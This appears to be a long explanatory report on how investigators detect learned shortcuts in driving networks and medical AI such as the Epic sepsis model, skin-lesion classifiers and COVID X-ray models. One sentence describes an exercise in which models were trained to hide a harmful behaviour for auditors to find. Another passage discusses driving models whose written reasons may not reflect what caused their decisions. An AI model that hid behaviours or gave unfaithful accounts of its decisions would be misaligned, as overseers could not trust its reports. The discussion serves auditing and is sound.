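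In the second case, the car was about to hit a delivery truck. Removing a feature associated with the road surface slowed the car and changed its path. The car avoided the truck in all three runs, but its progress score fell to about 0.75, compared with 1.00 for the car that avoided the box truck. One of three random changes to the same feature also prevented contact, which makes it less certain that the feature's meaning had much to do with the crash.

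In the box-truck case, the edit was also 10.3 times as large as the network's normal activity at that layer, and in the other case it was 2.5 times as large. A network may respond to such unusual activity in ways it never would on the road. The researchers also chose the edits by searching many features, strengths and combinations for ones that worked, and they selected all 16 cases from scenes used to train the features. They describe the results as preliminary and call for tests on unseen scenes.

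Small objects may be especially hard for these tools. The researchers trained features on their smaller dataset and looked for the single feature that best located each kind of object. The average score was about 0.65 out of 1 for roads, 0.32 for cars and 0.05 for traffic lights. A motorcycle's tail lights are also small points of light, so an investigator could easily fail to find a feature for them even if the network relied on their spacing.

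### Does a successful repair confirm the diagnosis?

Another way to check an explanation is to retrain the network on situations that target the supposed weakness. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) automates this in a driving simulator. The system looks for moments when a driving network concentrates on irrelevant parts of the image, is uncertain what to do, or changes its commands abruptly. It passes the images, heat maps and control commands from those moments to a vision-language model, which writes a diagnosis. A language model then designs new traffic scenes based on the diagnosis, and the researchers add them to the network's training data.

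They tested four driving networks on five dangerous situations, such as a sudden cut-in and a car coming the wrong way. Retraining raised the share of scenarios the networks completed without an infraction from 22–37 percent to 86–93 percent. Retraining on scenes from two other generators, which did not use this kind of explanation, raised it to 42–54 percent with one and 58–70 percent with the other.

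These large improvements don't prove that the diagnoses were right. The researchers built the test set by combining critical scenarios from all the generators, so it included the kind that SPHINX produces. The extra training may also have helped because the new scenes were more useful in general. A fairer test of the explanations would keep the rest of the system the same but give the scene designer a diagnosis from a different failure. If the networks then improved just as much, the original diagnosis would have added nothing.

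In one example, a network drove towards a wrong-way car with the throttle slightly open and braked fully only at the last moment. The vision-language model's description, "hesitant", was fair, but an investigator could have reached that diagnosis from the logged controls alone. After retraining, the network released the throttle and braked steadily. The published before-and-after frames come from different points in the two runs, so they don't show how much earlier it reacted.

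Do and colleagues tested whether their heat maps identified parts of the image that mattered. In a sequence of 13 frames, they covered the regions that the maps highlighted, and the network's steering changed clearly. Covering the same number of random patches left it almost unchanged. This is a proper intervention on the image, with a sensible control, but they tried it on only one short sequence. It also can't distinguish a shortcut from a good cue, since covering the edge of the road should affect the steering of any competent network.

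All of these driving results come from simulators, recorded datasets or supervised test vehicles, and none explains a fatal crash on a public road. In the published accounts of the Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, federal investigators used logs, video and physical evidence, and do not report examining features inside a network. No official crash investigation is known to have relied on interpretability results.

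### Can the tools find a shortcut nobody suspects?

Researchers can test whether interpretability tools reveal a shortcut by planting one. They add an artificial cue to the training images, confirm that the network relies on it, and check whether someone who doesn't know about the cue could find it from the explanations. In the 2022 paper *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues tested attribution maps, concept explanations and a method that ranks training examples by their influence on a decision. None was effective when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes indicated a shortcut in networks that did not have one.

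In a crash investigation, wrongly flagging a shortcut matters as much as missing one. If a saliency map highlights the tail lights for a network that judges distance correctly, the same highlight for the crashed car's network is weak evidence that it relied on a shortcut. Investigators can check for false alarms by running the tool on similar scenes that the car handled well.

Some later tools still require the user to know what the shortcut is in advance. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) calculates what share of a neuron's response area lies inside a region known to be misleading. The paper tests this on photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches appeared next to many harmless lesions but never next to cancers. The method found neurons that responded mainly to the patches, but the researchers had to mark the patches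 first.

Finding those neurons did little to repair the network either. With a patch added to the picture, the network recognised only 37 percent of cancers. Disconnecting the neurons that responded most strongly to patches raised this to 40 percent. Other neurons responded sometimes to the patch and sometimes to the lesion, so engineers could not remove the shortcut without also removing useful information. The researchers found it even harder to isolate neurons for the shortcut in vision transformers, a newer kind of image network.

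Sparse features offer a better chance of discovering something unexpected, because researchers can extract them without first choosing a cue to look for. Motzkus and Bernhard found a probable shortcut that nobody had planted in GTRS, a driving model that gives each possible path separate scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and so on. When they altered features that respond to a car ahead, the traffic-light score changed as well. Their explanation is that a car close in front often means a junction or a red light, so the network learned to use the car in place of the light.

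If the network uses a car ahead as a shortcut for recognizing a red light, it might judge red lights less well when its own car is first in the queue. The intervention shows that the car-ahead features affect the score, but Motzkus and Bernhard infer the reason from how often cars ahead and red lights occur together. To confirm the shortcut, they would need matched scenes in which a light is red with no car ahead, or a car has stopped with no light nearby.

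They also set three features to zero, starting with one that seemed to lower several of the scores. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, above the original network's 0.524. The car's progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54 because it drove more cautiously. The traffic-light score hardly changed, since it was already 0.999. The overall improvement was worthwhile, but the experiment did not test the suspected traffic-light shortcut. Removing three random features for comparison would help show how much the choice of features mattered.

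Automatic discovery still depends on people at the final step. The software can rank features by their effect on the brakes, but someone has to look at the images that activate a feature and work out what they have in common. If a feature was strongly active for both distant cars and nearby motorcycles, an investigator might attribute this to lamp spacing, or equally to darkness, lane position or the size of the vehicle in the image. The tool would have narrowed the search, but investigators would still have to test altered scenes to find out which explanation was right.

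### When a driving model writes out its reasons

Some driving models can describe their reasoning in words, which seems to give investigators something the other tools lack. Gagvani and colleagues mention DriveLM and Alpamayo-R1, which use large models to answer questions about a scene, and Hint-AD, which adds a language model to an existing driving network and aligns its text with the network's internal activity. Elluswamy said Tesla's network can also explain itself in words.

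Like other auxiliary outputs, such text may have played no part in choosing the car's path. A model might output "slowing for the cyclist" because people usually say that in such scenes, while something else triggered the braking. Tomov argues that natural-language explanations may be easy to understand but inaccurate. The concern is reasonable, though he offers no measurements to support it and was promoting CW-Net as the alternative.

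Oh and Lee's masking experiment gives some evidence for it, since their models' braking decisions were about equally sensitive to every kind of object. If such a model wrote that it was braking because of a particular pedestrian, that explanation might describe the hazard correctly but still be a poor guide to what caused the decision.

The written diagnoses in SPHINX are one step further removed from the driving network, because a different model writes them. That model receives the driving network's heat maps and control commands, but it infers the connection between them. An investigator should treat its text like an outside expert's opinion and check it against the heat maps and commands.

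Engineers can test a model's explanation in two ways. They can remove from the image the object the explanation names, then one it does not mention, and compare the effects on the car's decision. If the model writes its reasoning before choosing a path, they can also edit the text without changing the image, for example by replacing "the lorry is stationary" with "the lorry is moving away". If the planned path stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that sentence. If the path changes, the text can influence the car, though the original sentence may still have come from a shortcut.

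That last possibility would matter most for the tail-light hypothesis. A model that mistook a motorcycle for a distant car might output "vehicle far ahead, maintaining speed". That could be a completely faithful account of why the car did not brake, and it would help show that the distance was wrong. But it would not mention the spacing of the lamps, because the error would have happened before the model began generating the explanation.

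## How are shortcuts found in medical systems, where harm leaves no crash scene?

A fatal crash happens at a known time and place, and an investigator can work backwards from it. A medical system that gets a patient's risk wrong usually leaves only a number in the patient's record. The patient was already ill and might have died anyway, and the doctor may never have looked at the number. Researchers therefore tend to find medical shortcuts by comparing many patients or images, often without knowing whether the shortcut has hurt anyone.

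Even a serious harm can be hard to detect by comparing death rates. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Suppose that 10 percent of patients with sepsis die in hospitals with a good warning system and 11 percent in hospitals with a poor one. Researchers would need about 15,000 patients with sepsis in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) had 7,401 cases from four large health systems. Even with enough patients, researchers would learn only that the poor system had led to about 150 more deaths in its group of 15,000. They could not identify which patients would have survived with the better system.

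### Ink marks beside moles

Doctors often mark a suspicious mole with violet surgical ink before removing it, so a network trained on clinical photographs could learn to associate ink with cancer. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested a network approved in Europe as a medical device. Its training set contained more than 120,000 dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of the skin).

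The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the pictures to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| Photograph | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 |

The ink more than tripled the false alarms. This is strong evidence that the network used the ink, because the moles were the same and the ink was real, so the increase can't be a side effect of image editing. Heat maps of the network's sensitivity also highlighted the markings.

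The cropped pictures produced far fewer false alarms than the photographs that had never contained ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink. Perhaps it also cut out other misleading surroundings, or made the mole fill more of the picture. If the researchers had compared only the marked and cropped pictures, they would have blamed the ink for 55 false alarms, but the comparison with unmarked skin supports only 41.

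Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink marks were especially common in the melanoma pictures used for training. That is the obvious explanation, but confirming it would require counting the marks in the training images or retraining the network without them.

The ink shortcut leads mainly to unnecessary worry and surgery. The network might also underrate a melanoma because there is no ink beside it, which would be more dangerous. It missed one of the 23 unmarked melanomas and none of the marked ones, but with so few cases the true miss rate without ink could be from about 1 to 21 percent. The coloured patches that Le and colleagues studied did cause melanomas to be underrated.

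*Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, published in 2025, found a different weakness in a classifier trained on magnified images. The classifier missed 8 of 106 melanomas in magnified images and 38 of 106 in ordinary close-up photographs. This could kill someone if a clinic used the wrong kind of camera, but the close-ups may simply have been too unfamiliar, so the result isn't evidence of a shortcut.

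### Doctors' suspicions in a sepsis score

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes so staff could treat high-risk patients early. Its inputs included antibiotics, according to Wong and colleagues.

The first version was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than a neural network. It has the form

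log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …,

where p is the estimated risk, each x is an item from the patient's record, and each b is the weight that training gave it. Anyone with the weights could have looked up how much an order for antibiotics added to the score. But the model was proprietary, so outside researchers had to infer what it relied on from its results.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of these involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 percent. It still raised alerts in 18 percent of all hospitalisations, so only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis.

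The researchers also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. They measured 0.63 at Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Much of this gap came from disagreement about what the model should predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Clinicians had often already acted by the time sepsis began under Epic's definition. The study's senior author also pointed out that the model used antibiotic orders as an input.

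An antibiotic order is an excellent predictor of sepsis in old records. A doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the model's score, and the hospital later bills for treating sepsis. The model seems to have predicted the diagnosis, but its alert arrives after the doctor has started treatment. The patients who most need an alert are those nobody suspects of having sepsis, and they have no antibiotic order to raise their scores.

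Epic disputed the study, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company's director of nursing told the journalist Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that customers had reported a 20.6 percent fall in sepsis deaths. That figure is weak evidence, because hospitals that install a warning system often change other parts of their sepsis care. She also cited much better evidence, a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Staff received alerts for 285 emergency patients, while the system silenced them for another 313, and the first group got antibiotics sooner, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. A model can therefore rely partly on a poor cue and still be useful, at least in an emergency department with a team ready to respond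 to its alerts.

### Stopping the clock before treatment

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for the suspected shortcut without access to the model. Using scores the hospital's software had produced during 77,582 hospitalisations in Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they recalculated the model's accuracy from only the scores produced before certain events.

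| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Without the later scores, the model did no better than guessing. About 5 percent of hospitalisations involved sepsis, so staff could learn almost nothing from an alert at that stage.

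These results fit the theory about antibiotics, but they don't single out antibiotics as the cue. Among the individual orders, the AUC fell most, to 0.53, when the researchers excluded scores from after a blood culture. It fell to 0.61 when they excluded scores from after an order for fluids. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order several of these things at about the same time, along with other tests and closer monitoring. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encoded clinicians' suspicions, "perhaps unintentionally".

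An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information about each patient, which would lower its accuracy even if it used no shortcut. Kamran and colleagues made separate adjustments for this. A more direct test would delete the antibiotic order from each record, leave everything else in place and recalculate the score. This takes almost no computing with a logistic regression, but it requires the model's weights.

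### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, adopted a more common definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended training the model on each hospital's own data. These changes suggest that Epic took the criticisms seriously, despite what it said about the Michigan study.

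Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters, with the old one running silently in the background. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. If it relied on those orders as heavily as the old version seems to have, its AUC should have fallen much further.

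The new model may still rely partly on clinicians' actions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, published in April 2026, lists medication administration among the model's inputs. Its alerts are also often wrong. At a threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. When Wong and colleagues evaluated every score separately, instead of each hospital stay once, the AUC fell to between 0.72 and 0.83. Staff see the individual scores, so the lower figures may better reflect their experience of the model.

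The definition of sepsis can also hide harm. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. A patient who died with unrecognised sepsis, having had neither, would be counted as never having had it, so the data leave out some of the deaths in which a missing alert might have mattered most. An alert could also make itself look correct by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics, although the rate of recorded sepsis didn't noticeably change after the hospitals switched versions.

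Training the model locally probably makes it more accurate, but it means hospitals no longer share a single model. The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If investigators found a shortcut at one hospital, they would have to check for it separately at the others. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new model and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

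### X-rays that revealed their source

Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected that the networks were recognising where the images came from. Researchers had often taken all the COVID-19 images from one source and all the others from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two groups perfectly.

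The original groups had generally published instructions for building their networks, but not the trained networks. DeGrave and Janizek therefore built and audited hundreds of their own versions, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Their audits are good evidence that the usual method produces shortcuts, but they can't establish exactly what any one published network had learned.

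To train one set of networks, the team combined 408 COVID-19 images, many of them cropped from scientific papers, with images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays taken at a single American hospital. The networks did well on new images from the same sources. They lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain, drawn from collections of 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays and 96,270 others. Simpler networks did no better. The researchers considered whether the Spanish patients had milder disease that didn't show on an X-ray, but the drop remained when they counted only cases where a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

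A drop in performance doesn't reveal the cue, so the team used attribution maps. These often highlighted the lungs, but also the image corners and the letters radiographers add to mark the left or right side. As a second check, the team trained another kind of network to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like X-rays with it, and the reverse. This network changed the lungs, as a doctor would expect, but it also frequently changed the letters.

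The researchers then tested the letters by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In the X-ray without the disease, the new letters multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million (an increase of 13.85 in the log odds). For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the reported significance level implies that only four of these had a larger effect. These figures come from a single pair of images, so they don't establish how strong the effect usually is.

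An external test alone can miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken in images from both countries. If either was linked to COVID-19 in both collections, a network could use it as a shortcut and still pass a test at a new hospital.

Later researchers have looked for such cues before anyone trains a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, used networks that each responded to one property, such as sharpness or contrast, and checked whether that property alone could separate the COVID-19 images from the rest. It could in COVIDx, a public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled. This method can find only the cues that someone has built a network to detect.

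### Has a shortcut killed a patient?

Of the three systems, only Epic's is known from these investigations to have been in wide clinical use. The skin classifier was approved for the European market, but Winkler and colleagues tested it on photographs and did not follow what happened to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his university's computer science department, that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one of them, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, possibly only for research.

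None of the three investigations traced a death to a shortcut, or was designed to. To do so for a patient who died of sepsis without an early alert, an investigator would have to show that a model without the shortcut would have raised one, that staff would then have treated the patient sooner, and that earlier treatment would have saved the patient. Showing the first is feasible if the hospital has kept the model and the patient's record exactly as it stood at each hour. The second depends on what busy staff would have done, and the third can usually be shown only as a probability.

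Official reports seldom get as far as the first step. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm and malfunction involving medical devices in a database called MAUDE. *From model failure to system harm*, a review from September 2026, cites an analysis in which 16 percent of 266 reports about devices that use machine learning described actual harm. The review found no reliable estimate of how often such harm occurs. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, from 2025, questions how well MAUDE captures problems specific to these devices. One difficulty is that people can report only the errors they notice, and a late sepsis warning may just look like a difficult case.

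Recalls offer more detail, but mostly about ordinary faults. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), manufacturers had recalled 40 such devices a total of 113 times. Three quarters of the recalls involved software problems, such as wrong doses or missing scans. One manufacturer traced a device's false positives to a badly formulated laboratory probe, not to anything the software had learned.

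A shortcut would be easy to overlook in regulators' categories. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, a June 2026 study of 903 devices, found that one of the most common codes, cited for ten recalled devices, covers unexpected output. A network misled by surgical ink would fit that code, but so would one with a corrupted file or a badly calibrated scanner.

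## What can outsiders establish without the internals?

Most people with an interest in a fatal crash can watch what a system does but can't see its weights, activations, code or training data. They can still learn a lot by changing one thing and watching the output, as researchers did when they photographed moles with and without surgical ink. The closest equivalent for cars is testing on a track.

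### Motorcycles on the test track

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, rates how well cars avoid hitting what is in front of them. Until the end of 2022, it drove them at 12 and 25 mph towards a dummy passenger car, and by then every model it tested was earning the top rating. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports tests of five top-rated models, from Acura, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen and Volvo, at 31, 37 and 44 mph and with other targets added. The cars warned of a collision in about nine out of ten trials with the standard dummy car, but in only about seven out of ten with two dummy motorcycles.

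Police records of more than 160,000 crashes show a similar gap. Cars with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 53 percent fewer rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles than cars without them, but only 41 percent fewer with motorcycles.

IIHS now uses a harder test, at 31, 37 and 43 mph, with a motorcycle target in the middle of the lane and off to one side. According to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025), 22 of the latest 30 vehicles were rated good or acceptable. All the acceptable ones hit the motorcycle in the 43 mph test, some while still going more than 25 mph. All the poor ones hit it in the 31 mph test when it was in the middle of the lane. In March, IIHS (2026) reported that over 77 percent of 2026 models were rated good or acceptable, up from over 70 percent of 2025 models. The Tesla Cybertruck was among the vehicles with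 these ratings.

The latest results (IIHS, 2026), published on 8 October, cover 11 cargo vans and heavy pickups. One was rated good, one acceptable and nine marginal or poor, including two with no automatic braking. The motorcycle was the hardest target, and several systems neither warned nor slowed in most motorcycle trials.

These tests show that many systems respond worse to motorcycles than to cars, but not which difference is responsible, since a motorcycle differs from a car in width, shape, lamps and radar echo. David Kidd, who led the 2023 track tests, blamed the motorcycles' small size. In the same tests, the cars also warned less often for school buses and fire trucks, which counts against the simplest version of his explanation, that the software judges distance by assuming everything is as wide as a car. Software that assumed a width of 1.8 metres would place a school bus 2.5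 metres wide about 28 percent too close, which should if anything make it warn sooner. Perhaps the software recognised ordinary cars best and did worse with anything else.

The results are also a poor guide to the July 2022 crashes. The highest test speed is little more than half the speed of the Utah Tesla, and the cars in the 2023 tests came from other makers. IIHS could narrow down the cause by changing one feature of the target at a time. It already does something similar in its night-time pedestrian tests, which it runs once with low beams and once with high beams. Some of the vans and pickups did substantially worse with low beams, which is good evidence that the lighting mattered.

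### The steering at Mountain View

Owners ran a cruder kind of test after a crash in Mountain View, California. On 23 March 2018, Walter Huang was driving a Tesla Model X south on US Highway 101 with Autopilot on. At the left exit for State Route 85, the car steered into the gore, the paved wedge between the highway and the exit, and hit the barrier at its end at about 71 mph, killing him. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* gives the probable cause as Autopilot steering into the gore "due to system limitations" and Huang's failure to respond. He had probably been playing a game on his phone.

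The NTSB did not name the limitation in that statement. At its public meeting, staff said faded paint along the left of the lane might have caused the error, but they couldn't be sure, The Almanac reported. Video that could have helped was unavailable because the crash had badly damaged the car's computer. According to GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash*, staff thought the likely cause was a combination of faded lines, bright sunshine affecting the cameras and a vehicle ahead.

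A gore has a painted line on each side, one for the highway and one for the exit. Under the faded-line explanation, a car that loses the highway's line and follows the exit's will treat the gore as its lane, which leads straight to the barrier. *Hold the Line* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) reports that Google Street View showed the line on the left of the lane faded and half missing near the barrier. Tesla's lawyers later called it "faded and nearly obliterated", according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database. In the same lawsuit, an engineer testified that Autopilot was simply "designed" to follow painted lines. If so, a learned error in finding the line may have combined with a design decision to follow whatever line the software found.

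The car steered badly and also failed to stop. IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation* gives the timeline from the NTSB's preliminary report. The car began to steer left seven seconds before impact. At four seconds, it was no longer following the vehicle ahead. At three seconds, it began to speed up from 62 mph because Huang had set the cruise control to 75. It was then roughly 90 metres from the barrier, and braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in about 55. But according to The Almanac, its collision-avoidance system was not designed to detect a crash attenuator, the cushion in front of the barrier, which an earlier crash had already crushed.

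Within two weeks, other owners had reproduced the steering. Shantanu Joshi, who commuted along the same road, switched on Autopilot there and filmed his car swerving left towards the divider without warning, until he took the wheel. ABC7 News' *Tesla crash in September showed similarities to fatal Mountain View accident* (2018) also describes a recording from Chicago, in which a Model X headed for a barrier and its driver had to brake. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses markings toward barrier* (2018) reports that the steering in the Chicago case had kept following the left line.

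Investigators found from the data of Huang's own car that it had done something similar on the morning of 27 February, when it steered 6 degrees towards the gore and corrected itself two seconds later (GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*). KQED's *Apple engineer killed in Tesla crash had previously complained about Autopilot* reports that Huang had also told his wife that Autopilot had veered towards that barrier before.

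These incidents make a one-off fault in Huang's car unlikely, and the Chicago recording suggests that the cause was not specific to one road. But the owners repeated the failure without changing the conditions, so they could not separate the effect of the faded line from that of the sun or the vehicle ahead. An earlier Autopilot crash, in Hayward in September 2017, does not help, because it also involved a low morning sun and confusing markings. To separate the effects, someone would have to paint a gore on a closed track and drive at it with a fresh line and a faded one, under cloud and in sunshine, with and without a car in front. The owners had tried perhaps one or two of these eight combinations.

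### A stand-in for a closed network

Track and road tests are slow and only cover cues that somebody has thought of. *Patch Shortcuts* (Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, 2021) looked for unsuspected cues by training a second network with accessible internals, then checking whether its shortcuts also fooled the closed network.

The task was to decide whether a driving scene contained a car. The researchers treated ResNet-50, a common image network, as the closed network and looked only at its answers. The stand-in was a BagNet, which scores small squares of the picture separately (here 17 pixels across) and averages the scores, so each square's contribution to the answer is known exactly. Both networks were trained on images from A2D2, Audi's public collection of driving scenes, and got about 97 percent of the test images right.

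The researchers then took the 1 percent of squares that the BagNet scored highest as evidence of a car, and used the dataset's pixel-by-pixel labels to find the ones that contained no part of a car. Many of these showed buildings or vegetation, and some showed dustbins or a kerb. The researchers copied each square into 198 positions in its original picture, one at a time, and gave the altered pictures to the closed network. Its error rate on pictures without a car rose from 10 to 20 percent.

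Pasting anything into a picture creates artificial edges, so they ran controls. These are the average numbers of positions, out of 198, at which a pasted square changed the closed network's answer to a wrong one:

| Square pasted into the picture | Positions that caused an error |
|---|---|
| Suspected shortcut | 20.6 |
| Random square without a car | 11.9 |
| Suspected shortcut, replaced by its average colour | 8.0 |
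| Suspected shortcut, with its pixels shuffled | 5.3 |

The content of the squares therefore mattered, although random squares were more than half as effective. The method shows that two networks trained on the same data can share shortcuts, even if they are built differently.

This would help an outsider with the Utah crash much less. Rosenzweig and colleagues had the closed network's training data and unlimited queries to the network, and people outside Tesla have neither. A stand-in trained on other driving videos might learn different shortcuts, and it would miss any that only the closed network had. A BagNet never compares distant parts of a picture, so it could not measure the gap between lamps more than 17 pixels apart. The researchers expect that more shortcuts would carry over if the stand-in learned to imitate the closed network's answers, which would require access to those answers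 but not to the internals.

### Two models that agree on every crash

Even if an outsider had a long list of crashes and a plausible shortcut to explain them, a different shortcut might explain them equally well.

Two hypothetical driving models each have one flaw. The spacing model misjudges any vehicle whose tail lights are less than 0.6 metres apart, and the height model misjudges any vehicle whose tail lights are less than 0.7 metres above the road. Every recorded encounter so far has involved either an ordinary car or a low-slung cruiser motorcycle.

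| Vehicle ahead | Lamp spacing | Lamp height | Spacing model | Height model | On record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.5 metres | 0.9 metres | Brakes | Brakes | Yes |
| Cruiser motorcycle | 0.3 metres | 0.6 metres | Crashes | Crashes | Yes |
| Motorcycle with close-set lamps mounted high | 0.3 metres | 0.9 metres | Crashes | Brakes | No |
| Low trailer with lamps far apart | 1.5 metres | 0.6 metres | Brakes | Crashes | No |

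The models agree on every recorded event, so no analysis of those records can tell an investigator which one was driving. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations change by the ratio

P(records | spacing model) / P(records | height model).

Here the ratio is 1, so an investigator who started out thinking spacing twice as likely as height should still think so after a hundred more crashes with cruisers. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) suggests that real networks can be similarly hard to tell apart. One team trained pairs of models that performed almost identically on ordinary data, although one model in each pair had also learned a hidden harmful behaviour. A second team then had to work out which model that was.

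The table also shows how to separate the spacing and height models. Engineers could raise the lamps on a dummy cruiser by 0.3 metres, keeping the gap between them the same, and drive the car towards it. A car with the spacing model will hit the dummy, while one with the height model will stop. Real tests are noisier, so suppose the car would hit the dummy in 90 percent of runs with the spacing model and 10 percent with the height model. One collision then multiplies the odds of spacing over height by nine, and three collisions in three runs multiply them by 729.

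But a third model might respond to the lamps' brightness. If the dummy carries the cruiser's own dim lamps, this model will hit it as well, so the test that ruled out height does not rule out brightness. Engineers can fit brighter lamps and test again, but then someone may suggest that the model responds to the motorcycle's narrow outline or the rider's dark clothing.

The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of cues. Five cues, each present or absent, can occur in 32 combinations. A rule specifies whether the car brakes in each combination, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. After engineers test 20 of the combinations, 2¹² rules (4,096) still fit all the results.

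Most of those rules are contrived, and an investigator can reasonably set them aside because training tends to favour simple ones. The problem is more serious when several simple rules remain, and spacing, brightness and a narrow outline are all simple. An engineer with access to the internals can also compare what the network computes in the recorded crashes. The spacing and height models produce the same outputs in those crashes but calculate them differently.

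### Updates, small numbers and missing mileage

Outsiders usually test the manufacturer's current software, not the version that crashed. *Self-driving vehicles need to crawl before they walk* (The Long Tail Pipe, 2018) reports that an owner drove through the Mountain View site again after a 2018 update, and his car went straight on. Tesla may have fixed the fault, or the light and traffic may have been different that day.

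A fault can also come back. In 2018, a Tesla owner near Seattle found that his Model X steered towards a lane divider as if it were an empty lane. TechSpot's *Tesla Autopilot is steering towards lane dividers again* reports that the behaviour stopped after an update, returned that October, stopped again after another update, and reappeared in 2019 in his Model 3 with version 2019.5.15. Tests run while the behaviour was absent would have missed it, and a single test of a faulty version might have missed it too. Futurism's *Dangerous Autonomy* describes his video as showing the car passing the divider correctly several times before steering at it. A car that fails on one pass in five has a 41 percent chance of completing four passes without a failure.

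Rare failures need far more testing. If a car completes n runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Engineers would therefore need about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that a car misjudges fewer than one motorcycle in 10,000. Even that many runs might not show how the car handles real motorcycles, because the dummy used on a track is a simplified one.

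Crash records contain failures but hardly any successes. Even if FuelArc's count of five motorcycle deaths is complete, it is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere from 1.6 to 11.7 over a similar period. To calculate a death rate, an outsider also needs to know how often Teslas with driver assistance on came up behind motorcycles. To test the tail-light hypothesis, they would need that figure separately for darkness and daylight, and for motorcycles with one tail light and two. If four out of five crashes involved motorcycles with two tail lights, that would look suspicious, but not if four out of five motorcycles on the road at night had two.

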